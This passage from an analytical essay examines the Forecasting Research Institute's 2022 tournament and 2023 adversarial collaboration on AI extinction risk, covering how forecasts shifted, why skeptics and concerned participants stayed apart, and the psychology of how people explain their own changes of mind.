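Dropouts also make it harder to measure changes of mind. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters left before the end. Yet the final medians for AI include 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 or 30 of the 32 AI specialists, so they probably include the last forecasts of many people who had already left. Anyone who quit before meeting the other side would then count as unmoved. Karger agrees that this was a big problem and could have hidden some movement, though he thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed much anyway.

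The groups came somewhat closer on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but large gaps remained. For the shorter-range questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for FRI to measure convergence. Overall, Karger called persuasion "largely a wash".

It's unclear how precisely anyone meant these small numbers. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two groups in the tournament. When FRI showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell 600,000-fold, to one in 30 million, although nobody had given them any arguments about AI. Some seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, because when FRI removed the lowest examples, several people chose the new lowest number. FRI hadn't tried this on superforecasters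 or experts, who are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed. But the eightfold gap between those two groups could partly reflect different habits in using small numbers, which debate about AI wouldn't change.

The groups agreed more about what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the later survey, when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts. Karger draws the hopeful conclusion that people who disagree about a probability may still agree on a policy.

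### Forecasting the other forecasters

FRI also used reciprocal scoring to measure participants' intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well they knew what other people thought. It ranked the participants in each group by this measure and looked at the top fifth.

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
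| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

The people who best predicted others' forecasts were much less worried than their group as a whole. Hadshar reports that this held in both groups, for catastrophe as well as extinction. If skill at this task is a sign of good judgment, this pattern is a reason to trust the lower forecasts.

Some evidence links the task to accuracy. Karger and his collaborators divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and had them forecast events that would resolve soon. One group got no reward, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. So paying people to predict good forecasters can improve their short-term forecasts, but it doesn't follow that the people who do this best are right about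 2100.

The pattern could also arise if participants knew nothing about what others believed. If three such participants put the risk at 0.3%, 3% and 30%, and each assumed that everyone shared their view, the third would do worst by far, since the real medians were 0.38% and 3%. High forecasts would go with poor scores simply because they were unusual.

The detailed results help to separate these explanations. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. If superforecasters had merely assumed that everyone agreed with them, they would have guessed too low for the experts and done worse than the experts on that part, so they must have known that the experts were more worried.

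That knowledge may have been easy to acquire, however, because experts' estimates of extinction risk had appeared in earlier surveys and papers, while nobody had published superforecasters' estimates. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Experts could not draw on those discussions when guessing superforecasters' views.

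The result for the best-scoring experts is harder to explain away. Their median was 0.24%, far below the typical expert's 3%, so they can't have scored well just by being typical of their group. They could have scored well by thinking like superforecasters, since most experts lost points on that part of the task. But there were only five of them, so one or two different people could have changed the median a lot.

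The superforecasters who scored best at judging what others thought were further from the experts' forecasts than other superforecasters were. In Aumann's theory, by contrast, learning that a well-informed person is more worried than you are should make you more worried too. These superforecasters may have known the experts' numbers but given them little weight.

On balance, the scores are better evidence that very worried forecasters overestimated how many people shared their worry than that understanding the debate more deeply makes people calmer. A test of the second idea would compare people with the same forecast and score them only on how well they predict the opposite group.

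### Confirmation-seeking when nobody will check

In the journal version of the results, published in 2025, Karger and colleagues write that it would be puzzling for four months of discussion to have so little effect if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were "boundedly rational" (limited in time and attention) and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed as the risk of an embarrassing mistake fell.

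On this account, forecasters have a reason to look for holes in their own reasoning when they will soon find out whether they were wrong, as with a forecast of next year's computing prices. Those who forecast extinction by 2100 will never find out, so they can collect supporting arguments and ignore an opponent's objections without consequence.

Karger and colleagues offer two findings in support. Strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as one might expect if they had mostly paid attention to evidence and people on their own side.

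A difference of theory would also produce the first finding. Karger pointed out in the podcast interview that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Someone who expects runaway progress in AI and someone who expects a plateau could have made nearly the same forecasts for 2024 and very different ones for 2100, without either avoiding unwelcome evidence. Short-range questions also tend to have more data, which brings the forecasts of people with different priors closer together.

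The forecasts of extinction itself suggest that distance in time isn't the whole story.

| AI-caused extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Experts' forecast as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups is wider for later dates, but as a ratio it is by far the largest for the nearest date. This doesn't refute the explanation. The table compares whole groups, not the strongest proponents, and few people can mean anything precise by one in a million. Human survival to 2031 would also hardly count against an expert's forecast of 0.02%, so the question for 2030 offers hardly more feedback than the one for 2100. But the groups agreed on questions such as how AI systems would perform on standard tests by 2030, where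 they had both data and the prospect of being scored. The tournament can't show whether the data or the prospect of scoring led them to agree.

The second finding has an even more ordinary explanation, which is that people of all opinions overestimate how common their opinions are, partly because they spend time with others who share them. They would do this whether or not anybody was going to check their forecasts.

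If the explanation is right, it should also apply to skeptics, who had just as little to fear from being proved wrong in 2100. But their bias would be difficult to see, because a skeptic who starts at 0.4% and looks only for reassurance can fall by less than half a percentage point, while a worried forecaster who looks only for alarming evidence can rise by fifty points. So extreme forecasts among the worried don't show that they were more biased than the skeptics.

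Another possibility is that the disagreement wasn't mainly about AI. Participants who gave high forecasts for one risk tended to give high forecasts for the others. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about whether the world is fragile or resilient. It could also mean that some people are pessimists, or that they expect AI to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. If someone's forecast depends on how well they think governments and societies cope with shocks, weeks of argument about machine learning won't change it much.

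The best way to test the idea would be to tell a randomly chosen group of forecasters that a panel will publicly examine their reasoning within a year, and have the others answer the same questions without expecting a review. Everyone in the XPT faced the same incentives, so the explanation remains plausible, but several others fit the results about as well. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that short-range accuracy was unrelated to belief in existential risk, which doesn't favor either side.

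### Was it a fair test of argument?

Participants had a less psychological explanation. They said they had hardly debated AI at all. In an account that Alexander quotes at length, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, complained that the tournament spread persuasion "too thinly over 59 questions". The organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions and argued about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

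He also doubted that the experts could make the case. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and the sample included AI researchers with strong publication records. But the 32 AI specialists made up less than a fifth of all participants, and the organizers mixed them with experts on climate, pathogens and nuclear weapons. An average team would have had few people who could answer a technical objection.

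McCluskey himself found it hard to persuade others. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, as it had been several times before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey supposed that the man had other objections they never reached.

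Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread, where replies come hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind a disagreement, and his biggest open question afterwards was how much better the results could have been. He acknowledged that calls would have been harder to organize and analyze.

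Karger followed the discussions live, and his description partly supports the critics. Some exchanges were excellent, and in some of these a participant admitted forgetting a key fact and revised a forecast. Others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of argument, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would answer that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the two would keep repeating the same points.

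McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked people to suppose that powerful AI had arrived by 2070 and then forecast extinction by 2100, which allows a rough check of that guess. FRI used two definitions of powerful AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap systems that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak.

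| Forecast for 2100, survey respondents only | Superforecasters | AI experts | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 2.20 |
| Extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 1.84 |
| Extinction, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 1.12 |

If everyone assumes AGI, the gap shrinks by about a sixth, but if everyone assumes explosive economic growth, it shrinks by half, as McCluskey guessed. Only 23 experts answered these questions, so the difference between their 6% and 3% may be mostly noise. The questions also didn't define human extinction or restrict it to extinction caused by AI. Even so, much of the disagreement remains under both assumptions. Better arguments about AI progress could have narrowed the gap, but the superforecasters would still have been more confident that humanity could live with powerful AI.

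Alexander, who only read about the debate, put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before the tournament. The combined judgment of so many experts and superforecasters made him feel that he should lower his estimate, and he ended at 20% to 25%. McCluskey's account of the skeptics' reasoning kept him from going lower. He was tempted to defer to the skeptics as long as he imagined unnamed experts with unspecified expertise, but their actual arguments struck him as ones he had heard and rejected many times. Hearing an opponent's reasons can thus make someone trust the opponent's forecast less. If participants on both sides reacted as he did, more discussion would have given them more reason to keep their own forecasts.

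Karger accepts much of the criticism. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, and he regrets that when two people failed to converge, nobody stepped in to find out why they disagreed. But he points out that people could have thought for longer in any study, and he believes this one engaged experts and superforecasters more than any earlier work on the subject. FRI could test the critics' explanation. If the participants had kept disagreeing because AI was one topic among many, a smaller group that debated only AI should move closer to agreement. FRI recruited such a group in 2023.

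## The 2023 collaboration: eight weeks between two opposed groups

In FRI's second study, 22 people considered one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and its design addressed most of the complaints about the 2022 tournament, including some that critics published only after it was over. Even so, over the eight weeks the gap between the two sides' medians shrank by only about a fifth measured in percentage points and about 8% measured in log-odds.

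### Recruits, reading and calls

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed FRI or their fellow participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner.

FRI began recruiting the concerned group from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. It then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. These participants were chosen because others thought they could explain the case for AI risk clearly. McCluskey had found such explanations lacking in 2022.

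Some participants' first forecasts didn't fit their group's label. Two skeptics began at 3% and 1.5%, and three concerned participants began at 10%, 9% and 4%. The two skeptics may have drifted back toward a more typical view since 2022, or they may have been responding to the new question, which counted an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. FRI used a new forecast as the starting point, so any drift before the study doesn't count as convergence.

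The skeptics had more preparation to do than the concerned group. FRI asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series arguing that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no skeptical reading list for the concerned group.

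FRI also added the live calls and active moderators that the tournament had lacked. Every participant was to have a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Most of the discussion still took place in writing, on a forum where moderators opened threads about the main disagreements and intervened a few times when people became combative.

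FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to the ten-hour limit. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics also met more of their deadlines and wrote more emails, which made the researchers wonder whether the skeptics were simply more conscientious.

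Those totals overstate how much the two sides talked to each other. Four calls would take about four hours, or a twentieth of the median skeptic's total and an eighth of the median concerned participant's. Participants also spent time reading, posting on the forum, and writing forecasts and reasons for dozens of candidate cruxes.

### Where the forecasts ended up

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Percentage-point gap | Log-odds gap |
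|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| Median, end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
| Mean, start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 4.29 |
| Mean, end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 4.21 |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. In percentage points, nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group. In log-odds, the skeptics contributed about two-fifths of it, because their median's rise from 0.10% to 0.12% increased the odds by a fifth.

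The skeptics' mean moved the other way. It fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the concerned group, while their median rose toward it. The two most worried skeptics had become less worried, going from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%, and together they outweighed a colleague who rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. Judged by the means, the log-odds gap shrank by only about 2%. (The individual forecasts that FRI published give a final concerned mean of 23.4%, not 23.8%, but this makes little difference.)

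The medians depend on very few people. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. One concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and one skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. If those two had kept their first forecasts, neither median would have changed, even with everyone else's revisions.

Counting the people who moved in each direction is more robust. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo. If each of the six concerned participants had been equally likely to move up or down, all six would have moved in the same direction about one time in 32, so something probably pushed the group downward. But the changes varied a lot in size, and one person's drop from 60% to 30% makes up more than half of the group's total movement.

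Average log-odds can mislead when some forecasts are tiny. The skeptics' average rose by almost one unit, which would suggest they became much more worried, but two skeptics' changes account for more than all of the rise. One corrected a typo, changing one in a billion to one in a million, and the other moved from one in 100 million to one in a million. The other nine skeptics became slightly less worried on average.

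The two sides converged less than the AI experts and superforecasters had in 2022, in both percentage points and log-odds, even though they had calls, moderators and a single topic. The comparison is rough because FRI picked the 2023 participants for being far apart, and the skeptics had already been through one long debate. Still, the result counts against the idea that the tournament failed mainly because its participants were distracted.

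FRI also checked whether the two sides disagreed only about the most extreme outcome, by asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group. This gap is wider than the final gap on existential catastrophe in percentage points (31 against 20) but smaller in log-odds (3.84 against 5.34). So some of the disagreement, but less than half, is about whether AI would also kill the survivors of a disaster.

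The Forecasting Research Institute has released anonymized data and code, so others can try their own measures. A peer-reviewed version of the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Each side lists the other's arguments

People are unlikely to be persuaded by reasons they don't understand. In a survey at the end, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments people gave for their own position with those their opponents gave for it.

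| Position | As its supporters put it | As the other side put it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Many things would all have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction would take several failures, many of them unprecedented |
| Lower risk | Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing all humans is hard, even if killing a large number isn't |
| Higher risk | Nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals we intend | Alignment is a difficult technical problem |
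| Higher risk | Survival would need many things to go right | No equivalent |

Most of the arguments match about as well as those in the first three rows. Some participants could write in their opponents' voice. A skeptic with the alias Blake, presenting the concerned side's case, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Blake also wrote that they had no convincing answer to instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

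Alex Lawsen, who had taken part in the study, noticed the missing argument in the last row. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's March 2024 summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, he pointed out that the argument came first in the concerned group's account of its own position but was absent from the skeptics' version.

This argument matters because it reverses the skeptics' favorite one. If five things must all go wrong for AI to destroy humanity, and each independently has an even chance, the risk is about 3%. If five things must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same odds, the risk is about 97%. Two people can therefore reason in the same way and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which outcome requires many conditions.

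It is less clear that the skeptics had failed to understand this argument. A concerned participant, Wesley, made it to Blake on a call, and another, Teshi, wrote a comparison of the two styles of reasoning. The survey asked for the three best arguments, so a skeptic who had heard this one and thought it weak would have had good reason to leave it out. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite only one short comment to support it in their list of the concerned group's arguments.

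The concerned participants' descriptions of the skeptics' views also had gaps, which drew less attention. The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that there is too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. Neither argument is listed separately in the summary of what concerned participants wrote about the skeptics, though a few individual comments came close.

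So the survey shows that each side knew the main points of the other's case, but understanding a case takes more than that. A skeptic might write that alignment is difficult, meaning the kind of difficulty that engineers usually overcome, while a concerned participant might mean that nobody is likely to solve it in time. They would write the same sentence but have very different ideas of how strong the argument is. Another limitation is that FRI's own researchers judged how similar the lists were. In a stricter test, people who hold a view would try to tell real arguments for it from opponents' imitations.

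One forum exchange that Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce is better evidence of understanding than the lists. A skeptic called Kim doubted that AI capable of doing AI research would cause explosive progress. Kim argued that many technologies help to make more of themselves without explosive growth. Trucks, for example, deliver truck parts. Kim also argued that AI companies could already hire far more clever people but don't because of the cost, so not much would change if an AI researcher cost as much as a human one.

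Xander, from the concerned group, replied that companies struggle to find and train good researchers, and that AI researchers would be much cheaper. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cost six cents for 600 to 700 words. Kim answered that Google had plenty of money and still chose not to hire more researchers, so the returns must be too low. Another skeptic, Dean, added that data centers take years to build and that manufacturers probably couldn't make even five times as many chips.

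The participants responded to each other's reasoning as well as their conclusions. Kim had granted from the beginning that AI researchers more cost-effective than humans would be "a different story", so much of the argument was about how cheaply such AIs could run and how many there could be. Nobody conceded the main point, but they seemed to understand it.

Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people on each side thought the other had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding, since a person can enjoy a conversation with someone who has missed the point. FRI didn't ask participants during the project whether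 they felt the other group understood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" in their summary, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that poor engagement, weak participants and misunderstanding don't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" is more accurate. The study makes it unlikely that most of the disagreement came from people not having heard the arguments, but a subtler misunderstanding about how much weight the arguments deserve could have lasted through the eight weeks.

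### Whether other people would have moved

David Mathers, who had worked on the 2022 tournament, wrote in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that supporters of a long argument should trust it less if, after many hours, it hasn't changed the views of careful people with good forecasting records. Lawsen objected that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed with the concerned group. He added that several concerned participants had forecasting records at least as good as the superforecasters'.

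Mathers accepted that the skeptics weren't a random sample, but replied that the tournament's superforecasters had been much closer to one and hadn't moved toward the experts either. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, took a middle position. He thought the result was still somewhat informative, because skeptics could have started low and then risen a few points as debate exposed flaws in their early thinking.

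Sanders is right that this could have happened. But the skeptics had already spent up to four months in the tournament and still forecast below 1%, so FRI had left out any superforecaster whom those debates had moved above 1%. Someone who forecast 2% or 3% might have been easier to persuade. The result is good evidence about people with settled low forecasts but much weaker evidence about superforecasters in general.

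The study was a weaker test of whether the concerned group could be persuaded. Its members put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics, and nine of the eleven skeptics were generalists. One skeptic, forecasting the price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". The skeptical side may have been the one that lacked capable advocates on technical questions this time. A fairer test would include more AI researchers who think the danger is small.

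Neither side had test results to consider, though opponents in an adversarial collaboration normally do. FRI's participants proposed tests, but most of the answers won't be known until 2030. Until then, the study can show how much people change their forecasts when they hear arguments, but not how much they would change them when an agreed test goes against them. Rosenberg and colleagues also wonder whether it would help to have a smaller group of participants who work well together, more time, in-person meetings and teams of researchers to assist them. They don't know whether a similar project on another divisive topic would turn out the same way.

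The definition of catastrophe caused another problem. FRI would count AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This included cases where people used AI to build a terrible weapon. But the outcome had to be extinction or an almost permanent collapse. Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter about as worried as the concerned group, thought this covered only around a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI, because an AI system that seized power might well leave many people alive and the economy growing fast.

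Josh Rosenberg replied that the team had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for a lasting dystopia or for the loss of humanity's potential. The concerned advisers FRI consulted thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The choice still affects how we read the results, because someone who comes to expect a takeover that leaves survivors will lower their forecast without feeling any safer. One of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave roughly this explanation.

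The most serious gap in the design is the lack of a comparison group, which mattered especially in the spring of 2023. GPT-4 had just come out, the public and regulators were starting to react, and by the end of May many of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. Participants on both sides could follow this news while they debated, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave society's response to AI as the reason.

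## Why forecasters moved in 2023: the reasons they gave and what could explain them

FRI published the first and last forecasts of all 22 participants, along with the reason each person gave for any change. Most reasons are only a few sentences long, but they are the best record of what the participants thought had changed their minds.

### What the participants said

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts.

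| First | Last | Points lost | Log-odds lost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | 10 | 0.42 | AI might take over without killing everyone |
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 1.25 | Growing public and expert attention made a slowdown in AI research more likely |
| 25% | 20% | 5 | 0.29 | Important people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | 5.4 | 0.34 | Modern humans' effect on other human species looked less bleak than expected |
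| 21% | 18% | 3 | 0.19 | Regulation, left out of the original forecast, now seemed somewhat likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | 1.6 | 0.53 | None |

Rosenberg and colleagues count three of these people, who started at 60%, 25% and 21%, as responding to policy. The clearest case is the participant who went from 25% to 20% and wrote that the reaction of recent months had exceeded "my (fairly high) expectations".

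The other two cases are less clear. The participant who went from 60% to 30% said that events had "partially" driven the change, and described a shift in public opinion that had culminated in a one-sentence statement by leading figures in AI, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came out on May 30, a day before the study ended, so the participant must have written the explanation at the very end of the project or afterwards. The participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which is at least as much a change in their own reasoning as a change in the world.

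Only one of the six explicitly credited discussion. The participant who began at 65% wrote that forum debates and the study's ten-minute forecasting exercises had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. They now gave such futures a 10% chance, which matches the ten points they took off their forecast, so they may have been just as worried as before about AI taking over. The participant whose forecast fell from 22.9% to 17.5% had been comparing the arrival of AI with that of *Homo sapiens*, which other human species did not survive. Some new evidence made that comparison less frightening, but FRI removed the link to the evidence to protect confidentiality, so we can't tell whether an opponent supplied it.

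The skeptics' reasons were more varied. Nine skeptics gave a reason for a real change, not counting one who made no change and one who corrected a typo.

| First | Last | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | Up after a discussion of instrumental convergence, then down because AI progress might stall |
| 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with calculations for another question |
| 0.4% | 1.1% | A risky period while AI gains control over humans; AI might have no connection with humans at all |
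| 0.2% | 0.1% | A step-by-step estimate came out far lower |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about AI's development; people may come to depend on AI too much to restrict it |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | A closer reading of the definition; AI developers' own fears; unknown dangers |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | None for the fall; a partial rise because most other people's forecasts were higher |
| 0.05% | 0.07% | AI was advancing faster than efforts to act responsibly; 77 years is a long time |
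| One in 100 million | One in a million | A rise already seemed likely in future; no clear reason for the rest |

Several skeptics changed their forecasts without learning anything new about AI. On a call, the most extreme of them asked how likely events of the next seven years were to change their forecast. This skeptic guessed about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts its holder expects to make later. Someone at one in 100 million who sees an even chance of a tenfold rise, and otherwise expects no change, should therefore already be at 5.5 in 100 million. The skeptic noticed the inconsistency and multiplied their forecast by ten, then later multiplied it by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

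Comparing only the first and last forecasts also misses some of the movement. The skeptic who ended at 2% had earlier raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence, after talking to someone whose forecast was higher than the skeptic had expected. After the study formally ended, they lowered their overall forecast because companies were becoming more secretive and regulation looked "increasingly likely by the day", which might bring AI progress to a standstill. The table therefore shows a fall, although discussion had pushed this person upward. Another skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.3% and back to 0.2%. While preparing for a call, this person had worked out that if the economy shrank enough to meet the study's definition of collapse, at least 85% of the population would have died.

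Two skeptics also mentioned events. One expected regulation to stall AI, and the other, who ended at 0.2%, cited the fears of developers such as Hinton, who had begun warning the public that spring. Whether the concerned group was more likely to credit events depends on how we count these two. Five concerned participants and nine skeptics gave reasons. If three of the five and none of the nine credited events, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If we count the two skeptics, the figure is about 20%. The difference between the groups is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence.

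### How much of the fall the participants credited to events

The concerned group's forecasts fell by 55 percentage points in total. The three cuts that Rosenberg and colleagues attribute to policy make up 38 of those points, or 69%. In log-odds, they account for 57% of the total, because the fall from 4% to 2.4% counts for much more on that scale.

One participant, who went from 60% to 30%, accounts for 30 of the 38 points credited to events. Without that participant, events are credited with 8 of the remaining 25 points, or about a third. The same participant said that events were only part of the reason, so 38 points is an upper limit on what the participants themselves credited to events.

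The median tells a different story.

| Which changes we count | Concerned median | Concerned mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 28.4% |
| Only the three credited to events | 22.9% | 24.9% |
| Only the other three | 25% | 26.8% |
| All six | 20% | 23.4% |
| All except 60% to 30% | 20% | 26.1% |
| All except 25% to 20% | 25% | 23.8% |

The largest cut, to 30%, did not change the median because the new forecast was still in the upper half of the group. The median fell only because one forecaster went from 25% to 20%. That forecaster said the world had changed and did not credit any of the skeptics' arguments.

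Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) notes in its summary of the study, but few of them clearly credited outside events either. A surprising number credited the work FRI had set them, such as answering related questions or preparing for a call. These tasks might have changed some forecasts even if the participants had never met an opponent.

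### Events as news, and arguments as old news

The simplest explanation is that the participants correctly identified why they changed their forecasts. An argument should change a forecast only if it contains something the forecaster hasn't already taken into account. The concerned participants had probably heard the main skeptical arguments before, but in early April nobody could have known how governments and the public would respond to GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues say that participants got little new evidence about AI's future from discussion and online comments.

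This would also help explain the difference between the groups. The skeptics had more to read and worked far longer, so they had more chances to come across an unfamiliar argument or notice an inconsistency in their own forecasts.

The participant who went from 25% to 20% reasoned much as a forecaster should under the theory. This person had already expected a strong reaction and lowered their forecast only because the reaction was even stronger than they expected.

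But everyone in the study lived through the same events that spring. Eight of the eleven concerned participants didn't mention society's response as a reason for changing their forecasts, and five of those eight didn't change them. While some concerned participants lowered their forecasts because people were acting more responsibly than expected, one skeptic raised theirs because AI was advancing faster than "our efforts to act responsibly". The two sides may have begun with different expectations. Many skeptics already assumed that society would respond to danger, so a response wouldn't surprise them much, although one of them, Kim, had become more confident since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that governments would regulate AI.

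FRI asked participants to spend about an hour on whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve AI policies by the end of 2030. The policies came from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. All eleven concerned participants said adoption would make them less worried. Their median forecasts were a 36% chance of adoption, an 18% risk of catastrophe with adoption and a 27.8% risk without it.

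Someone with those answers would start with a forecast of about 24%. If news from Washington raised their estimate of the chance of adoption from 36% to 67%, their forecast would fall by three points, the same as the fall from 21% to 18%. To lower it by five points, they would have to think adoption 87% likely, and even certainty would lower it by only about six. These medians combine different people's answers, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the two smaller cuts are about as large as regulation could justify.

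The fall from 60% to 30% is much harder to explain this way. The participant was thinking of a coordinated slowdown in research, which could matter more than US regulation. But when FRI asked for quick forecasts about an enforced international pause of at least six months, the concerned group's medians were 9% with a pause and about 22% without one, a difference of only 13 points. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly note that concerned participants often expected policies to change their forecasts little, yet a few changed theirs substantially when policymakers began paying attention.

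A future study could ask participants beforehand what they expect to happen over the next two months, and what they would forecast after a strong or weak public reaction. If events cause the shifts, the participants most surprised by the news should change their forecasts the most, and by about as much as they had predicted.

### Whether people know what changed their minds

The participants may have been sincere but mistaken about why they changed their forecasts. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behavior,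 they often don't observe the cause but choose a plausible one, much as an outsider would.

Someone explaining a lower forecast of AI risk in May 2023 would have found the news an extremely plausible cause, because it was vivid, recent and obviously relevant. A skeptic's remark four weeks earlier might have influenced them more but been much harder to remember.

People also misremember what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In the first of two experiments, 128 students with clear views returned 7 to 11 weeks later and read a one-sided article on the subject. Students were more likely to change their belief if the article argued against it. When the students then tried to recall their original answers, they tended to remember them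 as closer to their new beliefs than they really were. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, concludes that we tend to underestimate how much a convincing article has swayed us.

An older experiment that Wolfe and Williams describe is closer to FRI's study because it involved conversation. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss busing to racially integrate schools. Each group contained students who agreed with one another and one person, secretly working for the experimenters, who argued the opposite case. The students' attitudes shifted toward that person's position, but they remembered their earlier attitudes as close to their new ones. People who don't realize that a conversation changed their view have no reason to mention the conversation when they explain that view.

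This kind of forgetting couldn't distort the size of the changes in FRI's study, because FRI had recorded the first forecasts, but it could distort the reasons participants gave for changing. A concerned participant might gradually absorb a skeptic's confidence in regulators and later remember having always been fairly confident in them. When their forecast fell, they would look for another reason.

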